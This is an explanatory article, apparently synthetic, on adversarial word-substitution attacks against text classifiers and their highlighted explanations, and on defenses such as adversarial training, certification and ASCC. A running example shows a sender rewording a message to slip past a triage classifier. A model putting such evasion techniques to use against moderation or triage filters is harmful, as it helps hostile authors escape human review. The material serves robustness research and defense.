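# Defenses for robust text classification and manipulation-resistant explanations

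## Text classifiers, highlighted evidence and the two things an attacker can change

A text classifier is a program that assigns each document to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it may label an email as spam or legitimate, a film review as positive or negative, or a document as relevant or irrelevant to an inquiry. People have long done similar work without computers, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give sorting mail and grading homework as examples in *Speech and Language Processing*. Many classifiers come with a method that highlights the words that contributed most to the label, so that a person can check the decision without reading the whole document.

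The label and the highlights both depend on the document's wording, which its author chooses. Most authors don't care what a classifier does with their text, but some care a great deal. Spammers reword their messages until the filter lets them through, and Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, name spam detection as a task where people try to evade the classifier in real life. People who post threats or illegal offers have the same reason to study a platform's moderation filter. Analysts who triage large numbers of documents may also face authors whose main aim is to be overlooked.

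Suppose such an analyst has a queue of more messages than anyone could read. A classifier labels each message relevant or irrelevant, and the analyst opens only those labeled relevant, looking at the highlights first. One message is "The shipment reaches the northern depot before dawn". The classifier labels it relevant, and the software highlights "shipment" and "depot".

### From text to label

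A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into them. *Behind the pipeline*, a page from Hugging Face's online course, traces the steps for the sentence "I hate this so much!". A tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with an integer from a fixed list; "hate" becomes 5223. The network then looks up a vector for each integer, made up of 768 numbers in this model. Further layers mix the vectors so that each one depends on the words around it, and a last layer reduces the result to one raw score, called a logit, per label. Here the logits are 4.17 for "negative" and −3.35 for "positive".

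The softmax function turns logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For the example, it gives "negative" a score of 0.9995 and "positive" a score of 0.0005, and the label is the class with the higher score. Many attack experiments use smaller networks that look up one vector per whole word, but these networks turn vectors into a label in the same way.

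Replacing a word with a synonym can change the label, because the two words have different integers and different vectors. Training usually places the vectors of words with similar uses near each other, but the remaining difference passes through every later layer. Jia and colleagues give the example of a film review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than". A normally trained network labelled the review negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) cites work reporting that large language models have the same problem when used as classifiers.

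### From label to highlights

An attribution is a score that measures how much a word contributed to the prediction. The highlighted words are usually the ones with the highest attributions. There are several ways to compute attributions.

Gradient methods use calculus. The gradient gives the rate at which a label's score changes when one number in a word's vector changes slightly, and a saliency map, as Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, define it, adds up the absolute gradients over all the numbers in that vector. The weakness is saturation: where the score has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for a word that matters a great deal. Integrated Gradients gets around this by following the score all the way from a blank input $b$ (every vector set to zero) to the real input $x$. For word $i$, with $j$ running over the numbers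 in its vector,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_j (x_{ij}-b_{ij})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions then add up exactly to the difference between the document's score and the blank input's score.

LIME does not need access to the network's internals. It makes many altered copies of the document by deleting words at random, and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a linear model to those scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the attributions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method and gave terrorism detection as one example of a task where people should not act on predictions on blind faith.

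SHAP also deletes words, but it computes a particular average. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took it from the theory of cooperative games, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are present, and the document has $M$ words, then word $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

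which is the average change in the score when the word joins the others, over every order in which the words could arrive.

A two-word example shows the arithmetic. With the rest of the depot message fixed, suppose the score for "relevant" is 0.20 with neither "shipment" nor "depot", 0.60 with "shipment" alone, 0.45 with "depot" alone and 0.93 with both. These scores, like all scores for this message, are invented. "Shipment" adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.48 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.44. "Depot" adds 0.25 or 0.33, so its attribution is 0.29. The two attributions add up to the whole rise of 0.73. Covering all eight words means scoring 256 subsets, and the number doubles with each further word, so SHAP relies on sampling for documents of ordinary length. Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME-style regression gives exactly these values if the copies are given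 the right weights, which differ from LIME's own.

Both methods run the classifier on texts like "The reaches the before", which nobody would write. Its scores on such fragments may be a poor guide to how it treats real messages, and a dishonest supplier can exploit the mismatch to build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on.

Many networks already compute attention weights, which can be displayed as highlights. Each weight is a number between zero and one that gives a token's share when an attention layer mixes vectors. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) report the main objection to using these weights as explanations, which is that quite different attention patterns can produce nearly the same prediction, so the displayed pattern can't be the unique reason for it. Defenders of attention reply that an explanation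 can be plausible without being unique, and that one should test whether it is.

Extracting a rationale requires changing the classifier itself, so that one part selects a set of words and a second part predicts the label from those words alone. The first part still processes the whole document, however, and rewording the document can change which words it selects.

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of the features. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because how much a word mattered depends on what is assumed to replace it when it is removed. The disagreement makes an attack harder to recognise, because odd highlights may come from the method rather than from the text's author.

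Highlights can still be very useful because they can reveal flaws that accuracy alone does not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

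### Two rewordings of one message

Now let the sender of the depot message swap a word or two.

| Message | Score for "relevant" (invented) | Label | Highlights |
|---|---:|---|---|
| The shipment reaches the northern depot before dawn | 0.93 | relevant | shipment, depot |
| The delivery reaches the northern warehouse before dawn | 0.31 | irrelevant | none shown |
| The shipment reaches the northern depot before daybreak | 0.91 | relevant | northern, daybreak |

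If the sender uses "delivery" and "warehouse", the message drops out of the queue and the analyst never sees it. If the sender uses "daybreak", the message arrives with the correct label and almost the same score, but the highlights now fall on "northern" and "daybreak". An analyst with four hundred messages left to read may mistake it for a remark about the weather. The message still contains "shipment" and "depot", so this second attack works only on a reader who trusts the highlights enough to skip the rest. It also doesn't change the number of correct labels. A sender could attempt both attacks at once, which would matter if somebody spot-checks the rejected messages.

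Real classifiers also show the second effect. Ivankay and colleagues built an automatic search for word swaps that change the attributions as much as possible while keeping the label. In one of their examples, a news item about an air base in Romania, the classifier's confidence in the correct category "World" fell from 0.99 to 0.97, while the correlation between the old and new attributions was −0.07. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pattern of attributions had stayed the same, and a value near zero means that the old pattern no longer predicts the new one. One of the swaps replaces "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which changes what the item reports, so the example is not entirely clean. In a second example, a short film review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" lowered the correlation to 0.18. A reader would find the new text strange, but its verdict on the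 film is the same.

A rewording counts as an attack on the label only if the correct label stays the same. Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025), in *Adversarial natural language processing*, illustrate word-level attacks by changing "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible", but this also changes the correct label, so the classifier should change its answer. To exclude such cases, researchers usually decide in advance which words the attacker may put in place of a given word. This list is called a substitution set.

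### Four kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test documents that the classifier labels correctly. It is the wrong measure to rely on when an author deliberately rewords a document, and there are three others to report alongside it.

Robust accuracy is the share of test documents that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted rewording. Defenders want to know this number, but it is usually impossible to compute. Jia and colleagues counted the permitted rewordings of film reviews from IMDB, a standard test collection, and found a median of $10^{31}$ per review. Researchers therefore look for upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy instead.

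Accuracy under attack is the share of test documents that the classifier still labels correctly after one particular attack has searched for a harmful rewording. Every document that the attack breaks is certainly not robust, but a document that survives might fall to a better search. Certified accuracy is the share for which somebody has proved that every permitted rewording gets the correct label. Here the error runs the other way, since a document without a proof may be perfectly safe and the proof method too crude to show it. On a line from 0 to 100%, with the spacing only schematic, the order is:

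```
0% |--- certified --- robust --- under attack --- clean ---| 100%
```

If all four figures come from the same test documents, and the attack and the proof allow the same rewordings, neighbouring values can be equal but their order can't reverse.

Jia and colleagues measured both limits for a small convolutional network on IMDB, once with ordinary training and once with training designed to make proofs possible. They attacked the network with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of reworded reviews and repeatedly alters and recombines them.

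| Training | Certified | Under attack | Clean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% | 89% |
| Designed for proofs | 74.2% | 75.0% | 81% |

The certified and attack figures come from the same 1,000 random test reviews. In the second row, they leave only eight reviews undecided, so accuracy on that sample under the strongest attack using only permitted swaps is between 74.2% and 75.0%. This robustness comes with an eight-point drop in clean accuracy. In the first row, the 7.9% accuracy under attack shows that the network is not robust. The 0.1% certified figure would be weak evidence by itself, because a network can be robust even when the certification method can't prove it.

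Accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy when both are measured on the same test documents. Bouri and colleagues report 79.4% clean accuracy for a network on IMDB reviews but 92.3% under one of their attacks, because they attack only documents that the network already labels correctly. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 73% of all documents, which can be compared with the clean accuracy. Their text also presents 90.7%, on a collection of questions from Yahoo! Answers, as certified robust accuracy, but their results table lists it as accuracy under a single search attack. It is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy and does not guarantee any level of accuracy. As a share of all documents, it comes to about 57%.

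## Writing down what the attacker may do

The 74.2% certified accuracy in the last table covers word swaps from one list. It does not cover a sender who misspells "depot", because misspellings are not on the list. To know whether a robustness figure applies to a given system, one needs a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can observe and may change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that most papers on defenses had studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. Their examples are mostly images and audio, but their questions also apply to text and fit on a short form.

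| Entry | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Aim | Change the label, move the highlights, or both |
| Starting text | One message the attacker must deliver, or any message of the right kind |
| Permitted changes | The kinds of edit and, for word swaps, the substitution set |
| Number of changes | A count, or a share of the words |
| Knowledge | The weights, the scores, the labels only, or just a similar model |
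| Queries | How many texts the attacker can submit and see the result |

The starting text matters because a spammer who only needs to get some advertisement through the filter has far more freedom than one who must deliver a particular message. The reader matters too. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who streams a boxing match illegally and crops the picture to get past an automatic copyright check. The cropping is obvious, but the viewers don't mind because they want to see the match. The recipient of the depot message will likewise put up with clumsy wording as long as the facts are clear.

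An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients to find which words matter. One who sees only confidence scores can learn nearly as much by deleting each word in turn and checking how far the score falls. One who sees only labels learns nothing from swapping a word until the label changes. An attacker with no access can still train a similar model, attack that, and hope the same rewording works on the real one. Researchers call these levels of access white-box, grey-box and black-box, but they don't agree on the meanings, so it is safer to write out what the attacker sees. For example, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) calls an attacker who sees confidence scores black-box, while *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) calls the same attacker grey-box.

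In practice, the number of queries can be the tightest limit on an attacker. Jin and colleagues' attack on BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words, 1,134 for IMDB reviews and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. A spammer with a test mailbox could make 166 queries, but would see only labels. Recent work models such restrictions more closely. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) assumes an attacker who sees only labels and has 50 sample texts, and *LBA* (2026) studies label-only attacks with small query budgets.

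### From typos to paraphrase

Here are some edits to the depot message that leave its content alone.

| Kind of change | Result | Word edits |
|---|---|---:|
| Typo | The shipment reaches the northern dep0t before dawn | 1 |
| Substitution | The shipment reaches the northern depot before daybreak | 1 |
| Insertion | The shipment safely reaches the northern depot before dawn | 1 |
| Deletion | The shipment reaches northern depot before dawn | 1 |
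| Paraphrase | By dawn the goods will be at the depot up north | 9 |

The last column gives the edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, counted in words and ignoring capitals. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Researchers more often count it in characters. If $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ characters of one text and the first $j$ of the other, then $D(i,0)=i$, $D(0,j)=j$, and

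$$D(i,j)=\min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+c\,\},$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two latest characters match and 1 if they don't. A program fills in the values from small $i$ and $j$ upwards.

Character distance works well for typos, such as "dep0t" for "depot", which is one edit, but it is a poor measure of changes in meaning. Replacing "dawn" with "daybreak" takes six edits and keeps the meaning the same. Changing "northern" to "southern" takes only two, yet it sends anyone who acts on the message to the wrong depot.

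*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed list of changes, including look-alike characters, misspellings that sound right ("wotch"), changed word endings, and irrelevant sentences added at the end. Its example of a synonym swap turns a "playful" romantic comedy into a "naughty" one. The swap arguably changes the meaning, which shows how hard it is to say what counts as a synonym.

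Paraphrasing used to be hard for an attacker, but now anyone can ask a language model to rewrite a statement so that it misleads a classifier, as *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) points out. Nobody can list all the paraphrases of a message, so most work on defenses addresses word substitution, where the possible changes can be listed.

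### Building a substitution set

Jia and colleagues build their lists automatically, adapting a method from the researchers who devised the genetic attack. They start with word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Without that adjustment, "good" and "bad" tend to be close together. The candidates for a word are its eight nearest neighbours in this space, excluding any beyond a fixed distance.

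A language model then removes candidates that don't fit the sentence. It computes the probability of the passage made up of the word and the six words on either side, once with the original word $x_i$ and once with the candidate $\tilde{x}_i$. The candidate stays on the list if

$$\log P(x_{i-6},\dots,\tilde{x}_i,\dots,x_{i+6}) \;\ge\; \log P(x_{i-6},\dots,x_i,\dots,x_{i+6}) - 5 .$$

With natural logarithms, this lets the new passage be up to about 148 times less probable than the old one, which is fairly lenient.

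In the original method, the attacker changed one word at a time and chose each replacement from the neighbours of the word currently in the text. A word could therefore move to a neighbour, then to a neighbour of that neighbour, and drift away from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues look up neighbours only for the words in the original document and allow one swap per position. This stops the drift and makes the set of permitted documents well defined, which any proof will need.

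The lists still contain some strange entries. In attacks on real reviews, "some of the worst writing" became "some of the toughest", "I can't wait till this comes out" became "I could n't wait unless this comes out", and "bad cliched writing" became "wicked corny writing".

Even short lists of alternatives allow many possible documents. The depot message has five content words: "shipment", "reaches", "northern", "depot" and "dawn". If each has eight alternatives, each position has nine options, counting the original word, and there are $9^5 = 59{,}049$ possible messages. A computer could classify all of them quickly. If the attacker may change at most two words, the number falls to $1 + 5\cdot 8 + 10\cdot 64 = 681$. The $10^{31}$ variants of a median IMDB review correspond to roughly 33 words with eight alternatives each, and the largest count Jia and colleagues found was $10^{271}$.

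Giving all the synonyms of a word one shared symbol would stop swaps from affecting the classifier, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings, because two words with a common neighbour need not be neighbours themselves. For example, "good" may be near "decent", "decent" near "passable", "passable" near "mediocre", and so on down to "bad". If every pair of neighbours must share a symbol, the whole chain must share it. Jia and colleagues tried this on their vocabulary of 50,000 words and found that 19,122 of them landed in one class. That class included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so a sentiment classifier could do little with it. Most of the remaining words had no neighbours at all.

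### The standard attacks

Tests of defenses often use four attacks. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn to measure how much the correct label's score falls. Starting with the word that caused the largest drop, it then tries up to 50 neighbours per word, subject to checks on part of speech and sentence similarity, until the label changes. It cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words.

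PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes its candidates from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. It starts with words that influence the classifier and have a damaging synonym. The genetic attack is the search Jia and colleagues used, with a population of 60 altered texts and 40 rounds. TextBugger mixes word swaps with misspellings, such as "grwat lezps of fith" in praise of a film.

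An attack's high success rate can come from a clever search or from loose rules about what the search may use. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than the genetic attack's, but when Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran both searches under TextFooler's rules in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, the genetic search succeeded more often, at 95.0% against 91.1%. It also needed about 3,226 queries per text, compared with TextFooler's 77. The rules can be hard to establish, since Jin and colleagues give the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement as 0.7, whereas Morris and colleagues list it as 0.5.

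### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

Attack designers usually ask a few judges to check the altered texts, and the findings tend to be reassuring. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), judges assessed IMDB reviews altered using the candidate lists of PWWS. They put 94% of the altered reviews in the right class and rated their similarity to the originals at 0.92 out of 1.

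Morris and colleagues suspected that judges should not be asked whether two texts are "similar", because long texts that differ in only a few words are similar no matter which words changed. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 is "agree" and 5 is "strongly agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed judges single highlighted word swaps with a few words of context. On a seven-point scale, TextFooler's swaps averaged 3.47 and those of PWWS 2.70. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 13% of those from PWWS scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). An attack usually changes several words, and if each swap has a 24% chance of being acceptable, the chance that three are all acceptable is $0.24^3$, or about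 1.4%. Averaging over the number of words that each attack changed, Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. The calculation treats swaps as independent, which they aren't, but Hauser and colleagues argue that the error probably makes the attacks look better than they are.

PWWS's swaps are bad mostly because they use synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, classified 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made in news items. Only 20.2% used a synonym for the word's sense in its sentence, and 75.4% used a synonym for another sense. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in "the agent recommends not to travel", but not in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee also examined the adjusted vector space that TextFooler and Jia and colleagues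 use. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in another sense. None were antonyms, so the adjustment does keep those out. WordNet's criteria for synonyms are strict, so some of the other neighbours may be good replacements, but the paper's examples suggest that most are not.

The usual filters do not fix this. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words of a news item with random common words, the sentence-similarity score mostly stayed above 0.80, and the threshold used in attacks is often around 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms gave about the same scores as replacing them with synonyms.

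The attacks can still do harm despite these results, because an attack on a label only requires that the altered text keep the same correct label. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people about short reviews altered by nine attacks. Here are their figures for three of the attacks ("genetic" means a faster version of the genetic attack).

| Text | Readers chose the correct sentiment | Readers suspected a computer |
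|---|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Genetic | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |

The reviews TextFooler altered read oddly, and many no longer mean quite what they did, but readers could still tell whether the reviewer liked the film almost as often as before. A classifier that gets them wrong has therefore made a real mistake. The odd wording matters only if someone would notice it. Sentiment also survives such changes unusually well. A review can lose half its details and stay negative, while losing even a few details from a message about a depot can send the recipient to the wrong place.

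Stricter rules make attacks succeed much less often. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until judges agreed, on average, that the swaps preserved meaning, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. These results are encouraging for BERT, but they cover only swaps that pass the filters, which also reject some swaps that people would accept.

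Later attacks have not solved the problem. The attack by Fazla and colleagues can delete words or replace them with words that are plausible in context according to a language model. On a fact-checking collection, it succeeded essentially every time against the classifier that was hardest to fool, with automatic scores, out of 1, of 0.84 for similarity of meaning and 0.97 for similarity of characters. But when human judges rated a sample drawn almost entirely from those attacks, they found that 7% preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Chen and colleagues had annotators check three other kinds of attack, and between 20% and 31.5% of the outputs were judged valid.

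By contrast, whole-text rewrites by language models seem to stay broadly consistent with the original. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) had 349 people judge whether statements followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. Rewrites by people did worse than the originals, but rewrites by language models did not. The researchers discarded the 70 worst human rewrites and none of the models'. This test is looser than requiring a rewrite to keep every fact. Even so, no substitution set describes whole-text rewriting, which is the most natural attack now available.

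### Sets that are too narrow or too wide

A set of allowed changes that is too narrow leaves out things a real attacker would do. If the list of substitutes for "shipment" lacks "consignment", a classifier can pass every test and still misclassify the message when the sender uses that word.

If the set of allowed swaps is too wide, some of them will change the correct answer. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, report that replacing "U.S." with "China" moved a technology story into the "World" category. They count this as a successful perturbation because the text stays coherent and is still mainly about technology. But the story now reports something different, and a classifier that ignored the change would be worse for readers who care which country the story concerns. Training against such a set teaches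 the classifier to ignore distinctions it needs, and testing with it counts some correct responses as failures.

The two errors affect proofs and attacks differently. A proof that covers a set of rewordings also covers any smaller set within it, while an attack that succeeds within a set also succeeds within any larger set that contains it. A defender who is unsure about a few word substitutions can include them and still get a valid guarantee, as long as the substitutions don't change the correct label, but the proof will succeed for fewer documents.

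### The form for the depot message

For a single message, a person can write the substitution set by hand. Suppose "shipment" may become "delivery", "consignment" or "cargo", "depot" may become "warehouse" or "storehouse", and "dawn" may become "daybreak" or "sunrise". "Northern" has no alternatives, because the recipient needs it. That gives $4 \times 3 \times 3 = 36$ messages, of which 24 differ from the original in at most two words. The defender can run the classifier on all 24 and know for certain whether any of them changes the prediction.

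In this form, the sender knows how the defense works, which is the cautious assumption for a defender. The two aims have separate columns because the analyst reads the message only if its label stays the same.

| Entry | Attack on the label | Attack on the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The label becomes "irrelevant" | The label stays "relevant", but the highlights miss the words for the goods and the place |
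| Starting text | This message; the recipient must learn what arrives, where and when | The same |
| Readers | The recipient, who tolerates odd wording | The recipient, and an analyst who might notice odd wording |
| Permitted changes | Swaps from the handwritten lists | The same |
| Number of changes | At most two words | At most two words |
| Knowledge | The type of classifier and its defense, plus a similar model; no weights or scores | The same, plus the highlighting method |
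| Queries | None to the analyst's system; unlimited to the similar model | The same |
| Not covered | Typos, insertions, deletions, paraphrases, code words agreed in advance | The same |

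## Training a classifier on adversarial text

Once the form is filled in, the defender knows which 24 wordings of the depot message the classifier must label "relevant". The most direct method is to train the classifier on the wordings it mislabels.

Training adjusts a network's weights, written $\theta$, to make a loss small. The loss $L$ is a number that measures how wrong the network is about one document. It is usually $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the score of the correct label $y$. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training documents as their authors wrote them. Adversarial training first replaces each document $x$ with the worst of its permitted rewordings, $A(x)$:

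$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\tilde x \in A(x)} L(\tilde x, y;\theta)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the rewording of each message with the highest loss, and the outer part changes the weights to lower the average of those losses. The original depot message scores 0.93, a loss of 0.07, so ordinary training has almost nothing left to correct. The version with "delivery" and "warehouse" scores 0.31, a loss of 1.17. If no other permitted wording has a higher loss, adversarial training uses that version to update the weights.

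The hard part of adversarial training on text is searching for the worst wording. A gradient gives the direction in which to move a word's vector to raise the loss, but no word lies one percent of the way from "depot" to "warehouse", so the search has to try whole words and run the network on every attempt. That is easy for 24 wordings, but *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of combinations for an average IMDB review at $6^{108}$, or about $10^{84}$. A greedy attack like TextFooler tries only a tiny fraction of them and still needs about 1,134 queries per review. One pass through the 25,000 training reviews would therefore take 28 million runs of the network, compared with 25,000 in ordinary training. The next pass needs a new search, because the weights have changed and the old worst wording may now be harmless.

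### Adding attacked examples to the training data

One shortcut is to run the attack once, against a normally trained classifier, and add the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) call this the simplest and most common kind of adversarial training for text.

Training a classifier on adversarial text helps most against the attack that supplied the examples. Raina and colleagues tested this on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, with DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. They took their examples from DeepWordBug, which introduces typos. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%, but accuracy under TextFooler, which swaps whole words, rose only from 17.8% to 22.4%. *TextBugger* (2018) had already pointed out that the defender has to know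 the attack and have plenty of its output, while attackers usually keep their methods private and can change the settings at any time.

Random rewordings need no search, but they seldom produce the harmful combinations. In Dong and colleagues' IMDB tests, a network trained on random combinations had about 33% accuracy under the genetic attack, 46 points below their own method. Jia and colleagues report a similar figure for data augmentation on IMDB, 35%, less than half of what they achieved with training designed for proofs of robustness.

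In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested eleven defenses on the same BERT model under the same attack rules. The attacker had up to 50 candidate replacements per word, a limited number of queries, and could change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in an IMDB review. Under the TextFooler attack, augmentation roughly doubled accuracy, from 19.1% to 38.6% on AG News (news items in four categories) and from 10.3% to 19.0% on IMDB. Against BERT-Attack, which takes its candidate words from a language model, augmentation raised IMDB accuracy only from 5.8% to 7.4%.

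### Searching among word vectors

A faster search alters the word vectors instead of the text. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every number in every word vector, so each step can adjust all the vectors in the document at once.

Let $X$ stand for the document's word vectors and $\delta$ for a change added to them. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for a harmful $\delta$ no longer than some limit $\epsilon$:

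$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert}\right), \qquad g_t=\nabla_{\delta}\,L(X+\delta_t,\,y;\,\theta).$$

Each step moves $\delta$ a distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If $\delta$ leaves the ball of radius $\epsilon$, the operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to the edge. After a few steps, the defender trains the weights on $X+\delta$. FreeLB is similar but also uses the gradients from the intermediate steps to update the weights, which wastes less computation. TAVAT gives each token its own limit and starts from the changes computed for the same token earlier in training.

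None of these methods needs a list of synonyms, and the altered vectors usually don't correspond to any possible text. People first used them on language models to improve ordinary accuracy, with a very small limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change. Li and colleagues found that this limit was too small for defense. Raising $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy on news items under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2% for PGD and from 30.5% to 45.8% for FreeLB. At $\epsilon = 1$ the limit has no effect, because $t$ steps of length $\alpha$ can't move $\delta$ further than $t\alpha$ from its starting point.

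They then dropped the limit and let FreeLB take more steps, calling this version FreeLB++. It kept 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB, the best results in their comparison. It also raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.5% to 95.1% on AG News and from 92.1% to 93.2% on IMDB, although making a model more robust might be expected to lower it. With too many steps, accuracy fell again on both clean and attacked text, presumably because the altered vectors no longer resembled the original document.

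### Staying between the substitutes

Training against a whole ball around a word's vector teaches the network to ignore many changes that no permitted word produces, because the ball extends equally in all directions while the word's substitutes lie only in particular ones. Suppose, with invented two-dimensional coordinates, that "depot" sits at (0, 0), "warehouse" at (4, 1) and "storehouse" at (3, 3). The smallest circle centered on "depot" that contains both substitutes has an area of about 56.5. The smallest upright rectangle containing all three words has an area of 12, and the triangle between them has an area of 4.5.

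The triangle is the convex hull of the three points, the smallest convex region that contains them. Dong and colleagues use hulls like this in their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC). When they projected real word vectors onto two dimensions, the hull covered on average 29.2% of the rectangle's area and 8.4% of the circle's.

Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the substitutes' vectors. For word $i$ with substitutes $s_1,\dots,s_T$, the original word included,

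$$\hat v_i=\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\,v(s_j), \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\hat w_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\hat w_{ik}}}.$$

The second formula is the softmax again. It makes the weights positive and sum to one for any values of $\hat w_{ij}$, so the search can follow the gradient without leaving the hull. Dong and colleagues run ten steps of this search per batch.

An average of 50% "depot", 30% "warehouse" and 20% "storehouse" is still not a word. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j w_{ij}\ln w_{ij}$, from the quantity that the search maximises. That mixture has an entropy of 1.03, while weights of 96%, 2% and 2% have an entropy of 0.20, so the penalty pushes the search towards a single real word. Adding the penalty raised a small convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

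*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), or DNE, describes a related method. It also mixes the vectors of a word's substitutes, but it draws the starting mixture at random and averages several predictions to classify a document. Dong and colleagues say its mixtures may drift away from single words during the search.

On IMDB, an LSTM (a small network that processes a text word by word) trained with ASCC reached 79.0% accuracy under the genetic attack and 77.1% under PWWS, compared with 20.1% and 11.7% for training within a ball. ASCC lowered clean accuracy from 88.5% to 82.5%. Most of the protection came from the word vectors, which ASCC also retrains. When Dong and colleagues froze those vectors and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way, it had 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for one trained on standard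 vectors.

BERT lost much more accuracy on clean reviews. Its accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, but its accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.2% to 77.5%.

### Why ASCC's results differ so much

Later tests of ASCC on IMDB agree with the first ones. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) reports 74.0% to 76.8% accuracy for two small networks under three attacks. But on Rotten Tomatoes, Raina and colleagues measured 15.1% accuracy for ASCC under TextFooler, lower than the undefended model's 17.8%.

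The substitution set is part of the explanation. Dong and colleagues trained and attacked with the same list, so the attacker could use only words that the hull already contained. That list, from Jia and colleagues, allows at most eight neighbours per word. TextFooler at its default settings chooses from up to 50 and accepts more distant ones. If "consignment" is the twentieth neighbour of "shipment", it may lie outside the hull, in which case ASCC has not trained the network to handle it.

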